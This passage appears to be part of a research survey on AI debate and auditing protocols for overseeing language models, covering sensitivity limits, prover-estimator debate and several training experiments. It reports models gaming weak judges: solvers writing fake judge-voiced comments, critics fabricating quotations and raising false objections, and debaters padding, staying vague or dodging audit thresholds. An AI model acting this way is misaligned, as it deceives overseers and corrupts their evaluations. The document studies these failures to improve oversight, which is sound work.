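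Noisy checks undermine this mechanism. A student whose true average is 0.8 may score 0.7 on a retest, and the rule would treat an honest report as a lie. Meir and colleagues therefore weaken the guarantee so that a truthful student gets at least the deserved grade on average, but not every time. In their simplest mechanism for noisy tests, the chance of a retest equals the reported score. A student who avoids the retest gets the report plus 0.25, and a student who takes it gets twice the retest score minus 0.75.

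A student with a true average of 0.8 who reports 0.8 gets 0.89 on average. Reporting 1.0 or 0.6 lowers that average to 0.85, so honesty is best. But if the honest student scores 0.3 on the retest, the grade is −0.15. The mechanism retests half of all students if their abilities are spread evenly. Versions that inflate grades less need harsher negative grades, more retests or both, and Meir and colleagues conjecture that without negative grades nothing beats randomly choosing between testing everyone and testing nobody.

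Their guarantee assumes the retest is right on average. A judge who can't follow advanced mathematics will instead mark down the same true theorem every time. The honest debater's best strategy is then to report a low chance of success for a claim it knows is true.

### How debaters avoid fines

When unsupported claims lose points, the easiest response is often to say less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions at length and gave them credit only if every claim had support. In one small model's answers to a biography test, the share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 52.2%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 5.2, so the number of true claims fell from about 4.8 to 2.7. This happened even though the reward included a deduction for uninformative answers. A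 version that also checked a summary of the model's reasoning produced about 6 true claims per answer.

Vague claims are safer for debaters than precise ones. "The treatment helps many patients" will pass audits that "the treatment cuts deaths by 12%" would fail, so a judge who gives both the same credit encourages debaters to be vague. Cross-examination helps, because the opponent can ask what "many" means and hold the debater to the answer.

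A debater can reduce the expected penalty for false claims by bundling them into one sentence that the judge counts as a single claim. Under the 5% audit rate and 20-point penalty, a debater who makes ten false claims separately expects to lose 10 points. Bundling them reduces the expected loss to 1 point, although the judge may still be persuaded by all ten. One fix is to fail the whole sentence if any part lacks support, but an honest debater who can support each part 90% of the time would then fail 65% of audits on a ten-part claim. Splitting every sentence into its smallest parts before the audit avoids this, though somebody has to decide what the parts are.

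Splitting claims in turn rewards padding. If the judge audits five claims per debate, a debater with one false claim among 20 has a 25% chance of having it audited. Adding 80 trivial truths reduces that chance to 5%. Models learn to pad when a reward counts supported claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that, for every method that gave long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained true but irrelevant claims, and that one widely compared reward rose with the number of such claims. Penalizing length is a crude remedy, and in the audit experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues it led to worse answers than having no audits.

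Rewarding detail is not a simple fix for brevity. When Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded their models for making more claims, the answers grew longer but were less accurate than those from any other method they compared. Rewarding relevance worked better in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). Judges preferred a model trained only for factual accuracy to its untrained version 43.5% of the time, and adding a reward for relevance raised this to 54.4%.

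Debaters can also learn which answers get audited. Wang, Du and colleagues compared random audits with audits of answers on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount. When audits used this threshold, 3.7% of answers landed just below it, slightly more than expected. The difference from random audits was not statistically significant, so this is only a first sign of evasion, but random audits have no threshold to stay under.

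Silence is the hardest response to penalize because it contains no claim to audit. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies models that report which factors influenced an answer. If the auditor concentrates on the reported factors, a model can avoid scrutiny of a factor by leaving it out. Allocating 10% of the audits without regard to the report was enough to make truthful reporting score better than complete silence on almost all the test cases, though a model might still gain by leaving out a few factors. A debate judge could similarly reserve some audits for questions that neither debater raised, such as whether a debater accepts an objection that it never answered.

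## Rejecting arguments that fail if any one step is wrong

In the 1,024-leaf argument, a single false leaf overturns the conclusion, and a random audit almost always misses it. Developers can reject such arguments instead of raising the penalty. Under this rule, a debater loses for offering an argument that a few errors would overturn, whether or not anyone finds an error in it. Li and colleagues built a debate protocol on this idea.

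One AI debater, conventionally called Alice, answers the question, splits her answer into subclaims and says which of them are true. The other, Bob, can then either show that her conclusion depends too heavily on individual subclaims, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick one subclaim to pursue. Alice splits that subclaim in turn, and after a fixed number of rounds the judge rules on the remaining subclaim.

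### Sixty-six papers or fifty

In Li and colleagues' example, an AI agent called Alice has to defend a statistical assumption in a social science project she carried out. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, so a majority is 50. Each subclaim concerns one paper.

Alice says that 66 of the papers, two thirds, support the assumption. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even without knowing which ones, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of landing on a false subclaim.

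Now suppose Alice says only 50 papers support the assumption. If just one of them is wrong, the majority reverses, but checking a paper at random would find the error only 2% of the time, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the protocol, he doesn't have to find the error. Alice loses once he points out that a single error would reverse the result.

| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest she must have wrong if the claim is false | Bob's chance of picking a wrong one | Sensitivity |
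|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The developers choose the highest sensitivity they will accept. With a limit of 4, Alice has to name at least 66 papers.

This limit rejects some true claims. If exactly 60 papers support the assumption, it is justified, but Alice loses immediately if she reports that number. She does better by falsely claiming that six more papers support it. Her split then passes, and Bob picks one of the six false subclaims only 9% of the time. Seventeen debates would expose this exaggeration only about 80% of the time, compared with more than 99% for a false assumption. Li and colleagues' guarantee that Alice does better by being honest covers only claims with an honest argument under the limit, so it does not apply here.

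Alice could also cheat by leaving out 30 papers that disagree with her. Under the rule for combining subclaims, which all parties agree on beforehand, a debater therefore has to lose if she proposes a split that the judge can't easily see is valid. This adds another penalty for honest work that is hard to check, because even a valid split loses if it is obscure.

### Defining sensitivity

The measure in the table is *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. It comes from the mathematical study of how many questions an algorithm must ask to find an answer. Roughly, if Alice's conclusion is false and Bob doesn't know where the errors are, his best strategy for choosing a subclaim gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

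The exact definition starts from the answers Alice has given. A set of subclaims is decisive if reversing her answers on all of them, and on nothing else, would reverse her conclusion. Give each decisive set S a weight w(S) of zero or more. Then

ρ = the largest possible total of all the w(S), provided that, for every subclaim, the weights of the decisive sets containing it add up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, meaning that it maximizes a sum subject to limits that are also sums. Every linear program that has a best solution comes with a partner that gives the same value. Here the partner puts a weight t(i), also zero or more, on each subclaim i:

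ρ = the smallest possible total of all the t(i), provided that, in every decisive set, the weights of the subclaims add up to at least 1.

Bob takes his strategy from the partner program and picks subclaim i with probability t(i)/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she got wrong form a decisive set, because correcting all of them would correct the conclusion. Their weights t(i) add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

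Suppose a drug counts as effective if its main trial was properly randomized and at least one of two laboratories reproduced the result. Alice claims that the trial was properly randomized and that both laboratories reproduced the result. The smallest decisive sets are the trial alone and the two laboratories together. Each can have a weight of 1, so ρ is 2. In the partner program, the trial has weight 1 and each laboratory has weight 1/2, so Bob should pursue the trial half the time and each laboratory a quarter of the time. If the conclusion is false, either the trial was flawed or both laboratories failed, and Bob catches either problem half the time. If he picked evenly among the three, he would catch a flawed trial only a third of the time.

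The uneven weights are the main difference from the robustness that Chen and colleagues require for their proofs without an opponent. Their condition treats all answers alike and requires the result to survive errors in a given share of them. The drug argument does not survive one error in three if that error is about the trial. A result that survives errors in 10% of its answers has a sensitivity of roughly 10 or less, so robustness implies low sensitivity, but low sensitivity does not guarantee robustness. Chen and colleagues also need the whole computation specified at the start, while Alice can make up her splits as the debate goes on.

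For a majority vote, Bob can compute the weights with one division. An arbitrary rule for combining 99 subclaims could have close to 2^99 decisive sets, far too many to list, so in practice the rule has to be simple.

### Three rounds of splitting

When every split has a sensitivity of at most 4, Bob moves from a false claim to a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. After three rounds, the chance that the judge sees a false subclaim is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. This holds even if each claim splits into 99 subclaims, which gives the full tree 99³ = 970,299 leaves. In general, the chance is at least 1 in ρ^d, where ρ is the bound on sensitivity and d is the number of rounds, regardless of the number of subclaims per split.

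If developers run 293 debates on the same question, each ending in one ruling by the judge, they expose a false answer with 99% probability. An honest Alice wins every debate as long as she knows the answers to all her subclaims and keeps each split under the limit. Honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice for each debater whatever the other does.

The proof treats the judge's rulings as true, but real judges make mistakes. If the judge wrongly faults 1% of true leaves, an honest Alice loses at least one of the 293 debates about 95% of the time, so developers would have to compare how often debaters lose. If the judge also wrongly accepts 1% of false leaves, an honest Alice loses 1% of debates and a lying one can keep her losses to about 2.5%. Telling these two rates apart takes several hundred debates per question.

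The low rate of exposure also weakens the training signal. A lying Alice can win up to 63 out of 64 single debates, so a reward for each win favours honesty only slightly. As with audits, developers could make up for this with a penalty 63 times as large as the reward. But in the one training experiment that compared them, frequent, mild penalties worked better than rare, severe ones like this.

### Long proofs lose too

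A chain of reasoning in which every step must hold has the highest sensitivity possible for its number of steps. A chain of 99 steps has a sensitivity of 99, because each step is decisive by itself. If one step is wrong, Bob can do no better than pick a step at random, which gives him a 1 in 99 chance of finding the error.

Alice can get each split under the limit by cutting the chain in half. Splitting it into "steps 1 to 512 are correct" and "steps 513 to 1,024 are correct" has a sensitivity of only 2. But she needs ten such splits to reach a single step, and their sensitivities still multiply to 2^10 = 1,024. With three rounds and a limit of 4, a chain can have at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 steps. The longest allowed chain therefore has about as many steps as the number of debates it takes, on average, to catch one error in it.

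The 1,024-leaf argument from formal logic fails if any one step is wrong, because "A" and "A implies F" both have to be true at every split. A correct argument with 1,024 sound leaves has the same structure and the same sensitivity at every split. A protocol that stops after three rounds rejects both. If the developers allowed ten rounds, they would need about 4,700 debates to catch the false leaf with 99% probability, so the judge would do better to read each of the 1,024 leaves once.

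Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural for subjects that depend on fuzzy human judgement, where a conclusion that needs every piece of evidence to be right deserves suspicion. Small doubts about each step compound, so a judge who is only 99% sure of each of 1,024 steps loses little by rejecting the argument.

Mathematics is different because its steps are not fuzzy. A proof of 1,024 steps is ordinary, and mathematicians do not distrust it just because every step must be correct. If a proof can be written in a formal language, a program such as Lean can check every step and nobody needs a debate. The rule is a problem for work between fuzzy arguments and formal proofs, such as an informal proof, a long derivation in physics or an argument that a program never crashes. In these cases every step matters, the steps are fairly reliable, and no program can check them.

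### How much searching is unavoidable

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on the same arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can put questions to the judge and see the answers but has no information about how the judge reaches them. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that decides whether the conclusion is true, with a probability of error of at most ε, must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. For 90% accuracy, three rounds with a sensitivity of 4 require at least 52 questions, and the 1,024-leaf argument requires at least 820.

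The proof compares a world where all of Alice's claims are true with one where the judge's answers differ on a decisive set of leaves, making her conclusion false. High sensitivity guarantees that, however the checker distributes its questions, there is some decisive set they will probably miss. Alice can give the same answers in both worlds, so the checker can tell them apart only if it asks about a leaf in that set.

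This bound applies to the total of Bob's questions and the judge's questions, because the proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker. It doesn't imply that a person has to answer 820 questions. With doubly-efficient debate the judge can answer just one, but the debaters then have to go through the entire argument themselves, so the total work is no smaller.

The bound also applies to one argument, not to the claim it supports. If a conclusion is supported by both a long chain and a majority of independent studies, Alice can present the studies, and the lower sensitivity applies. The bound assumes that each leaf is a different question. If every leaf of a chain were the same question, the judge could settle the whole chain with one answer.

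Getting below ρ^d on a sensitive argument requires knowledge that the black-box model leaves out. For example, Chen and colleagues show that when the source is a low-degree polynomial, its structure lets the judge settle everything with a single question. Computer scientists have long known that protocols become much more powerful when they can use the inner workings of a computation as well as its answers. Li and colleagues doubt that this will help when the answers come from people, because the protocol would need something like the code that implements human judgement.

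They see more hope in the debaters' limitations. In the proof, a lying Alice answers every question just as an honest Alice would if the conclusion were true. An actual model might not be able to keep that up over a long interrogation, and Bob, who can solve the same problems as Alice, might be able to exploit her failures. Nobody has found a protocol that lets him do this.

### The stability condition in prover-estimator debate

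The idea of limiting sensitivity came from prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025. Alice, the prover, splits the claim as before. Bob, the estimator, only estimates the probability of each subclaim. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. She earns points when his estimates in one round are inconsistent with his estimate in the round before, in the direction she predicted. The points at stake grow each round. In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces Bob's estimates.

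This removes the advantage of an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice makes a 100-step argument with exactly one false step, and neither debater knows which step it is. Bob gives each step a 1% chance of being false. Alice can't identify the one step where his estimate is badly wrong, so she earns almost nothing.

Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. If all 100 steps are true, he can insist that the conclusion is false because some unknown step is wrong, and again give each step a 1% chance of being the wrong one. His estimates are consistent, and each is only one percentage point from the truth. Alice knows that he is wrong about the conclusion by 100 points, but she can't find a step on which he is wrong by more than one. The trick fails against an honest claim that 66 of 99 papers support a result, because to deny the majority Bob has to be off by about 26 points on at least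 one paper.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*, which limits how much small errors about subclaims can change the conclusion. They compare it with the sensitivity analysis in a medical review, where researchers drop each study in turn to see whether the overall finding survives. The original definition did not let errors grow from one level to the next. The revised condition lets them grow by a factor of up to ρ, which is exactly the same as limiting fractional block sensitivity to ρ. Over d rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1) of the largest stake in a single round. For three rounds, that is 1/256 with ρ = 4 and 1/100,000,000 with ρ = 100.

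An honest Alice needs stability to win, but even without it, an honest Bob can keep Alice from gaining by lying. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) therefore describes stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

Beth Barnes, who had identified the obfuscation problem, replied that she had always thought of it in those terms. A judge can avoid accepting false claims by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part is accepting honest arguments that look the same. She thought the protocol did not solve the examples in her original post. She also noted that the original definition excludes any argument in which errors can add up, including a proof that needs every step. The revised definition allows short chains of steps but still excludes long ones.

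How much this excludes in practice depends on how often an honest debater can find a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that one exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each judgement in an argument, since a majority vote among them outweighs individual errors. In code review, for instance, Alice would supply many tests of a program's behaviour, so that her case for the program holds even if a few tests prove little.

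The evidence has to be independent, though, and the protocol doesn't check that. If eleven studies are each right 80% of the time and err separately, their majority is right about 99% of the time. If all eleven used the same faulty dataset, the majority is no better than one study. An argument made stable by such a vote can lead the judge to accept a false claim, so here the condition does affect safety.

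Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have built steadier arguments from separate lines of evidence. But she also thought it easy to find things a model knows that can't be supported by such an argument. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggested a test in which the debaters argue over whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem, and they can see the proof but the judge can't. A debater could easily describe other valid proofs that the textbook might have used. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

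Li and colleagues' protocol handles the same class of problems with a stronger guarantee, which holds for each question separately, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions. Bob's job is also easier because he only has to sample, so he can easily handle 99 subclaims. In prover-estimator debate, the known bound on the size of a good estimator grows with 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims in a split. For ten subclaims, that factor is already about a million.

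### A first attempt at training

The proof for prover-estimator debate shows that a good estimator exists, but it doesn't provide a way to train one. It constructs Bob's estimates by repeatedly correcting them against the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure because the true answers are unavailable. The proof leaves open whether ordinary training would find such an estimator.

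Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested this kind of debate with small language models on QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages of several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct. The prover split the claim into parts, the estimator gave a probability for each part, and the prover chose which part to pursue. When the debate reached a simple enough claim, a much stronger commercial model judged it several times, and the majority ruling was used.

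The prover and the estimator both started as copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Guan and Hou trained them for up to 100 rounds. They updated the estimator every round to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's rulings. They updated the prover every fifth round by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers. This schedule follows the theory, in which the estimator adapts to whatever the prover is doing.

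Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy on subclaims fluctuated around 60% with no upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the untrained model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it could see the passage.

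Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory do not automatically work in training, and they call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence is too weak to show that the failure is structural. A prover that barely changes has not responded to its incentives, good or bad, and models this small may be unable to break a claim about a long story into sensible parts. They describe direct answering and ordinary debate as comparison methods but report results only for trained and untrained versions of the prover-estimator game, and they give no accuracy on questions outside training.

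The experiment also did not test the stability condition. Guan and Hou had the judge rule repeatedly on each final claim to reflect that requirement, but repeated rulings only make the judgment of that claim more reliable. They don't stop the prover's conclusion from depending on a single subclaim. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow to save computing power and planted no hidden errors, so the models never faced an obfuscated argument.

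For the next attempt, they recommend first training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and limiting the prover to a few fixed kinds of subclaim, such as "this passage contradicts that answer". Fixed forms would also suit Li and colleagues' protocol, since Bob can calculate the sensitivity of a split only if he knows how its parts combine. Li and colleagues give proofs but no experiments, so the limit on sensitivity has not yet been tested with trained debaters.

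## When a debater falsely complains that a claim is unsupported

A *spurious objection* is a complaint that a correct argument is wrong, incomplete or unsupported. Any rule against unsupported claims gives the opponent a reason to make such complaints. Suppose a judge would accept a correct solution 90% of the time, and the critic earns whatever share of the reward the solver loses. A critic who agrees that the solution is correct earns 0.1 on average. A critic who falsely says the fourth step lacks a proof, and brings the judge's acceptance rate down to 70%, earns 0.3.

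A critic can write "This step isn't justified" in four words, while the answer may take a paragraph, and the critic can then call each sentence of that paragraph unjustified too. Every proof stops at facts the reader is expected to know. Whether the complaint is fair therefore depends on which facts the judge thinks a proof may leave unproved, and a persuasive critic can influence that.

Language models make few such complaints before they are trained to debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the debaters had no debate training, and the critic was free to agree with the answer. Critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, adding a critic made judges accept wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and they rejected right answers about as often as before.

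The same experiments also showed how a dishonest critic could succeed, since a judge that takes the critic's word will believe false objections as readily as true ones. One of the weaker judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

### Correct solutions called incomplete

A team in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, trained debaters under these incentives in 2026. One copy of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, solved a competition mathematics problem and another copy criticized the solution. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the judge. The critic gained whatever the solver lost. In the longer of two formats, the solver replied to the critique and the critic then gave the final reply.

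The team tested the models on problems they had not trained on. The solver's accuracy rose throughout training. With the small judge, it ended up between that of a solver trained without a critic and that of a solver trained on the known answers. But in the longer format, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

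The transcripts showed why. The critic had learned to condemn every solution as incomplete and below the standard of a proof, in harsh and repetitive language. The problems asked only for an answer, so a solution could be correct without meeting that standard. In the longer format, the critic also learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

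A stronger judge, Qwen3-30B, gave almost perfect verdicts at the start of training. It also came to reject more correct solutions, though more slowly and to a smaller extent than the weaker judge.

The solver kept improving while the judge got worse because the training compared eight attempts at the same problem and rewarded each one for beating the average. Suppose half the attempts are right, and the judge accepts 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The average acceptance rate is 20%, so right attempts still score 10 points above it and wrong ones 10 points below. If the judge accepted 90% and 30% instead, the gap would be three times as large, but right attempts would be favored in both cases. The training signal disappears only when the critic persuades the judge to reject right and wrong solutions equally often.

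Each version of the experiment ran only once, so the differences in accuracy between training methods could be partly due to chance. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that the problems were so easy for the model that it had little to learn about solving them or criticizing solutions. The critic's behaviour is better established, since it appeared with both judges.

### Debate training at Google DeepMind

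Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model acted as both solver and critic, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

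| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The known answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the known answers, about 45%. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that the gain lasted. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. A developer without known answers would see only the rising scores and would not know when to stop.

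The solver trained without a critic learned to mislead the judge by writing comments in the voice of the judge, or of an imaginary critic who could find no flaws. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a real critic in the debate, the solver did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts.

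### Real gaps, quibbles and fabrications

The critic in this study learned two main kinds of complaint. The first pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped or failed to justify, and the judge found these complaints convincing. One problem amounts to finding the smallest possible product of two sums, the sum of three positive numbers and the sum of their reciprocals, when the numbers multiply to 1 and the two sums add up to 8. The solver showed that the first sum can't be less than about 3.62, assumed that it could equal that value, and got 15.86.

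The critic objected that the solver had not shown that 3.62 was possible, and said that it was impossible. The judge confirmed this with algebra. At that value, the three numbers would all have to be equal, but three equal numbers with a product of 1 add up to 3. The true minimum is about 15.97, so skipping that step gave the solver the wrong answer.

The second kind of complaint was a quibble about the problem's wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

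The critic also made false complaints about missing proof. In one debate, the solver had to find every x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence, and correctly answered 64 and 1/4. The critic said the solver hadn't proved these were the only values. But the solver had reduced the problem to a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions, and had found both. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the complaint.

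Instructions to be honest did not prevent this. The default prompt described the critic as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but later it rarely conceded and behaved like a critic told to argue against every solution. When Kenton and colleagues trained the same model only to say whether solutions were right, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

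Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely fabricated quotations from the solution or falsely said that the solver had misread the problem, and it put its accusations in bold type and capital letters. The judge often believed these accusations. The weakened judge's verdicts stayed accurate for longer when the solver could reply to the critique, but the reply made no difference with the normal judge.

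These results do not measure the effect of the judge's rule against solutions that cite advanced results "without providing a complete proof of the cited result", which applied with and without a critic. The normal prompts for the solver and critic did not mention the rule, so they could have discovered it only from the judge's votes. The MATS team did not vary how its judge treated unsupported claims either. Both studies show that critics learn to allege missing support when doing so is rewarded, but not how much more often they would do so under a stricter rule. Measuring that would require training debaters with and without the rule and comparing how many correct solutions the judge rejects.

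### What a word limit costs

Kenton and colleagues got these results only after limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critiques grew much longer. The judge tended to be swayed by length, so the critic won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed. With a limit, training was stable, and the three limits gave similar peak accuracies. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy held up. The researchers think debate training with current models normally leads players to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

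In a commentary on the study, Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a length limit may also block substantive critiques. The objection about the value 3.62 took around 70 words and concerned a single step. Explaining an error that depends on several distant parts of a solution could take several hundred. A bare allegation that a step lacks support fits within even a short limit. A short limit therefore stops critics from winning by length alone, but it restricts those who want to demonstrate an error more than those who only allege one.

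In a test without a critic, the researchers made the solver write its solution as numbered steps, each with a maximum length, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that following the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics. They did not study the transcripts, so it is unclear whether the judge found the steps easier to check.

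The commentary also argues that false objections are acceptable if the solver still improves. After training, developers would use only the solver's first answer and discard the critic, so the critic can, like a lawyer, make the strongest possible case whether or not it is true. "This means that Bob may lie," the commentary says of the critic. This is reasonable if the critic is a separate model. In this study, however, the solver and critic shared weights, so the model that would answer users' questions had also been rewarded for bluster. The study did not test whether the habit spread to its other answers.

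A critic that isn't trained to win might avoid the problem. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this by sampling instead of training. For each of 28 programming, puzzle and formal proof questions, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. The researchers simulated a better-trained solver by picking the one the judge scored highest among ten solutions, and a better-trained critic by picking the most damaging of ten critiques. Adding a critic improved the chosen solutions on the programming and formal proof questions, where choosing solutions by the judge's score alone had led to overfitting. Replacing ordinary critiques with the most damaging ones made almost no difference.

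Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in early experiments, where a critic that did not train alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than using no critic. Choosing the best of ten samples is much milder than training, and it can't teach a model a trick that works on every question. Arcadia Alignment also says its samples were too small to detect modest benefits from a better critic.

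### Making false objections costly

The MATS team suggested two remedies for its critic's behaviour but has not tested them. The first is to penalize the critic heavily if the solver can show that an objection is spurious. In the example at the start of this section, a false complaint gains the critic 0.2. If the judge recognizes such complaints as false half the time, a penalty above 0.4 makes the critic lose points on average by making them.

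The penalty also falls on honest critics whose objections the judge misunderstands. If a true objection is so hard to explain that the judge calls it spurious 80% of the time, a critic who raises it under a penalty of 0.5 loses 0.4 on average, probably more than it gains from the other 20%. The penalty also gives the solver a reason to call every objection spurious, so the judge has to rule on accusations from both sides.

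The second suggestion is for both debaters to write their final statements at the same time. The critic would no longer see the solver's last statement before writing its own, but it could still save a new accusation for the end, when the solver can't answer it. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) describes a stricter rule in American policy debate, where speakers can't introduce new arguments in the closing speeches, and the side that has to prove its case speaks last.

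In the discussion below that post, a former competitive debater who now works on AI debate proposed adapting this rule. The judge would consider only arguments that appear in a debater's first speech or respond directly to something new. He also proposed letting a debater give up a few points to add another round, as with recursion payments. If a late accusation puts 0.2 points at risk and another round means giving up 0.01, the solver will add the round to answer it. But he and another commenter thought human debating was more useful as a source of warnings than of rules, since years of competition have taught debaters to exploit every format.

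Evidence on whether replies help is mixed. Replies helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, they raised accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, they made no difference. A reply helps against a false objection only if the judge can tell which debater is right.

Developers could also reward critics for agreeing with correct solutions, since a critic that gains nothing by conceding has reason to object to everything. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in early experiments, but the results were no better than with no critic. They give few details, so a well-designed reward for conceding might still work.

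### Checking whether the alleged fault exists

A more direct remedy is to check the objection itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to grade and write mathematical proofs. The setup involves no debate, but the grader acts much like a critic, and it developed the same fault.

The grader reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap gets 0. A solution that cites a paper for a result without proving that result can't score 1. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs by hand, and in training the grader received a higher reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

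The training did not reward true complaints over false ones, so the grader could earn full reward while inventing the problems it listed. Suppose the mathematicians gave a proof 0.5 because it skipped a case. A grader that also gave 0.5 but blamed a sound step would have received the same reward as one that found the missing case.

Shao and colleagues added a second check, which they call *meta-verification*. Mathematicians rated a sample of the grader's reports on whether the alleged faults were real and justified the score. The researchers trained a second model to give such ratings and multiplied the grader's reward by them. A grader that gave the right score but invented a fault could now earn nothing. The second model's average rating of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores remained as accurate as before. Part of that rise may come from the grader learning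 what the second model accepts.

The researchers then used the second check to label new proofs without human help:

1. The grader assesses each proof several times.
2. Whenever it reports a fault, the second check runs several times, and the fault counts only if a majority of these runs confirm it.
3. The proof gets the lowest score that any assessment gave it, if enough of the assessments with that score hold up.
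4. If no assessment finds a real fault, the proof gets full marks. In all other cases, the researchers discard it or send it to a mathematician.

If each run of the second check has an independent 20% chance of confirming an invented fault, a majority of five runs will confirm it about 6% of the time.

For the hardest competition problems, the system stopped searching once a proof passed 64 separate assessments, so even rare false complaints would have delayed the acceptance of sound proofs. With this method, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

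Shao and colleagues also rewarded a model for admitting faults in its own proofs. After writing a proof, the model grades it. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's actual score, plus up to 0.24 for an accurate and well-founded self-assessment. If the proof is worthless, the model gets 0.24 for saying so and nothing for calling it perfect. A debate could use a similar formula to reward critics who accurately report that they found no fault, provided that the solution's correctness is determined independently of the critic's report.

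The second check is easier than the first because it starts from a specific accusation. A judge looking for an error in a ten-page proof has to read all ten pages, but may need to read only page six to check an alleged error there. Debate is supposed to give judges this advantage. But a specific accusation can also persuade a judge who does not check it.

In one of Arcadia Alignment's programming problems, a walker moves at random around a star-shaped network, and the solver has to compute the average number of moves needed to visit every point. The solver guessed a formula. One critique found that the formula seemed to match on small cases but insisted that it must fail elsewhere, and the judge still gave the solver a 59% chance of being right. Another critique said that the answer for a centre with two neighbours was 4, while the formula gave 6, and the judge put the solver's chance at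 zero. The formula is wrong, but the correct answer for that case is 5, so the winning critique had also miscalculated. The judge in these tests gave a one-word verdict with no room to work through the arithmetic. A second check that did the arithmetic would have found both mistakes.

### Objections that nobody can check

Checking objections works for competition mathematics because the checker can see a fault in a short written proof. If the critic says a step divides by zero, the checker can look at the step. It can also reject a complaint that misdescribes the proof, such as the claim that the solver had not shown that 64 and 1/4 were the only answers.

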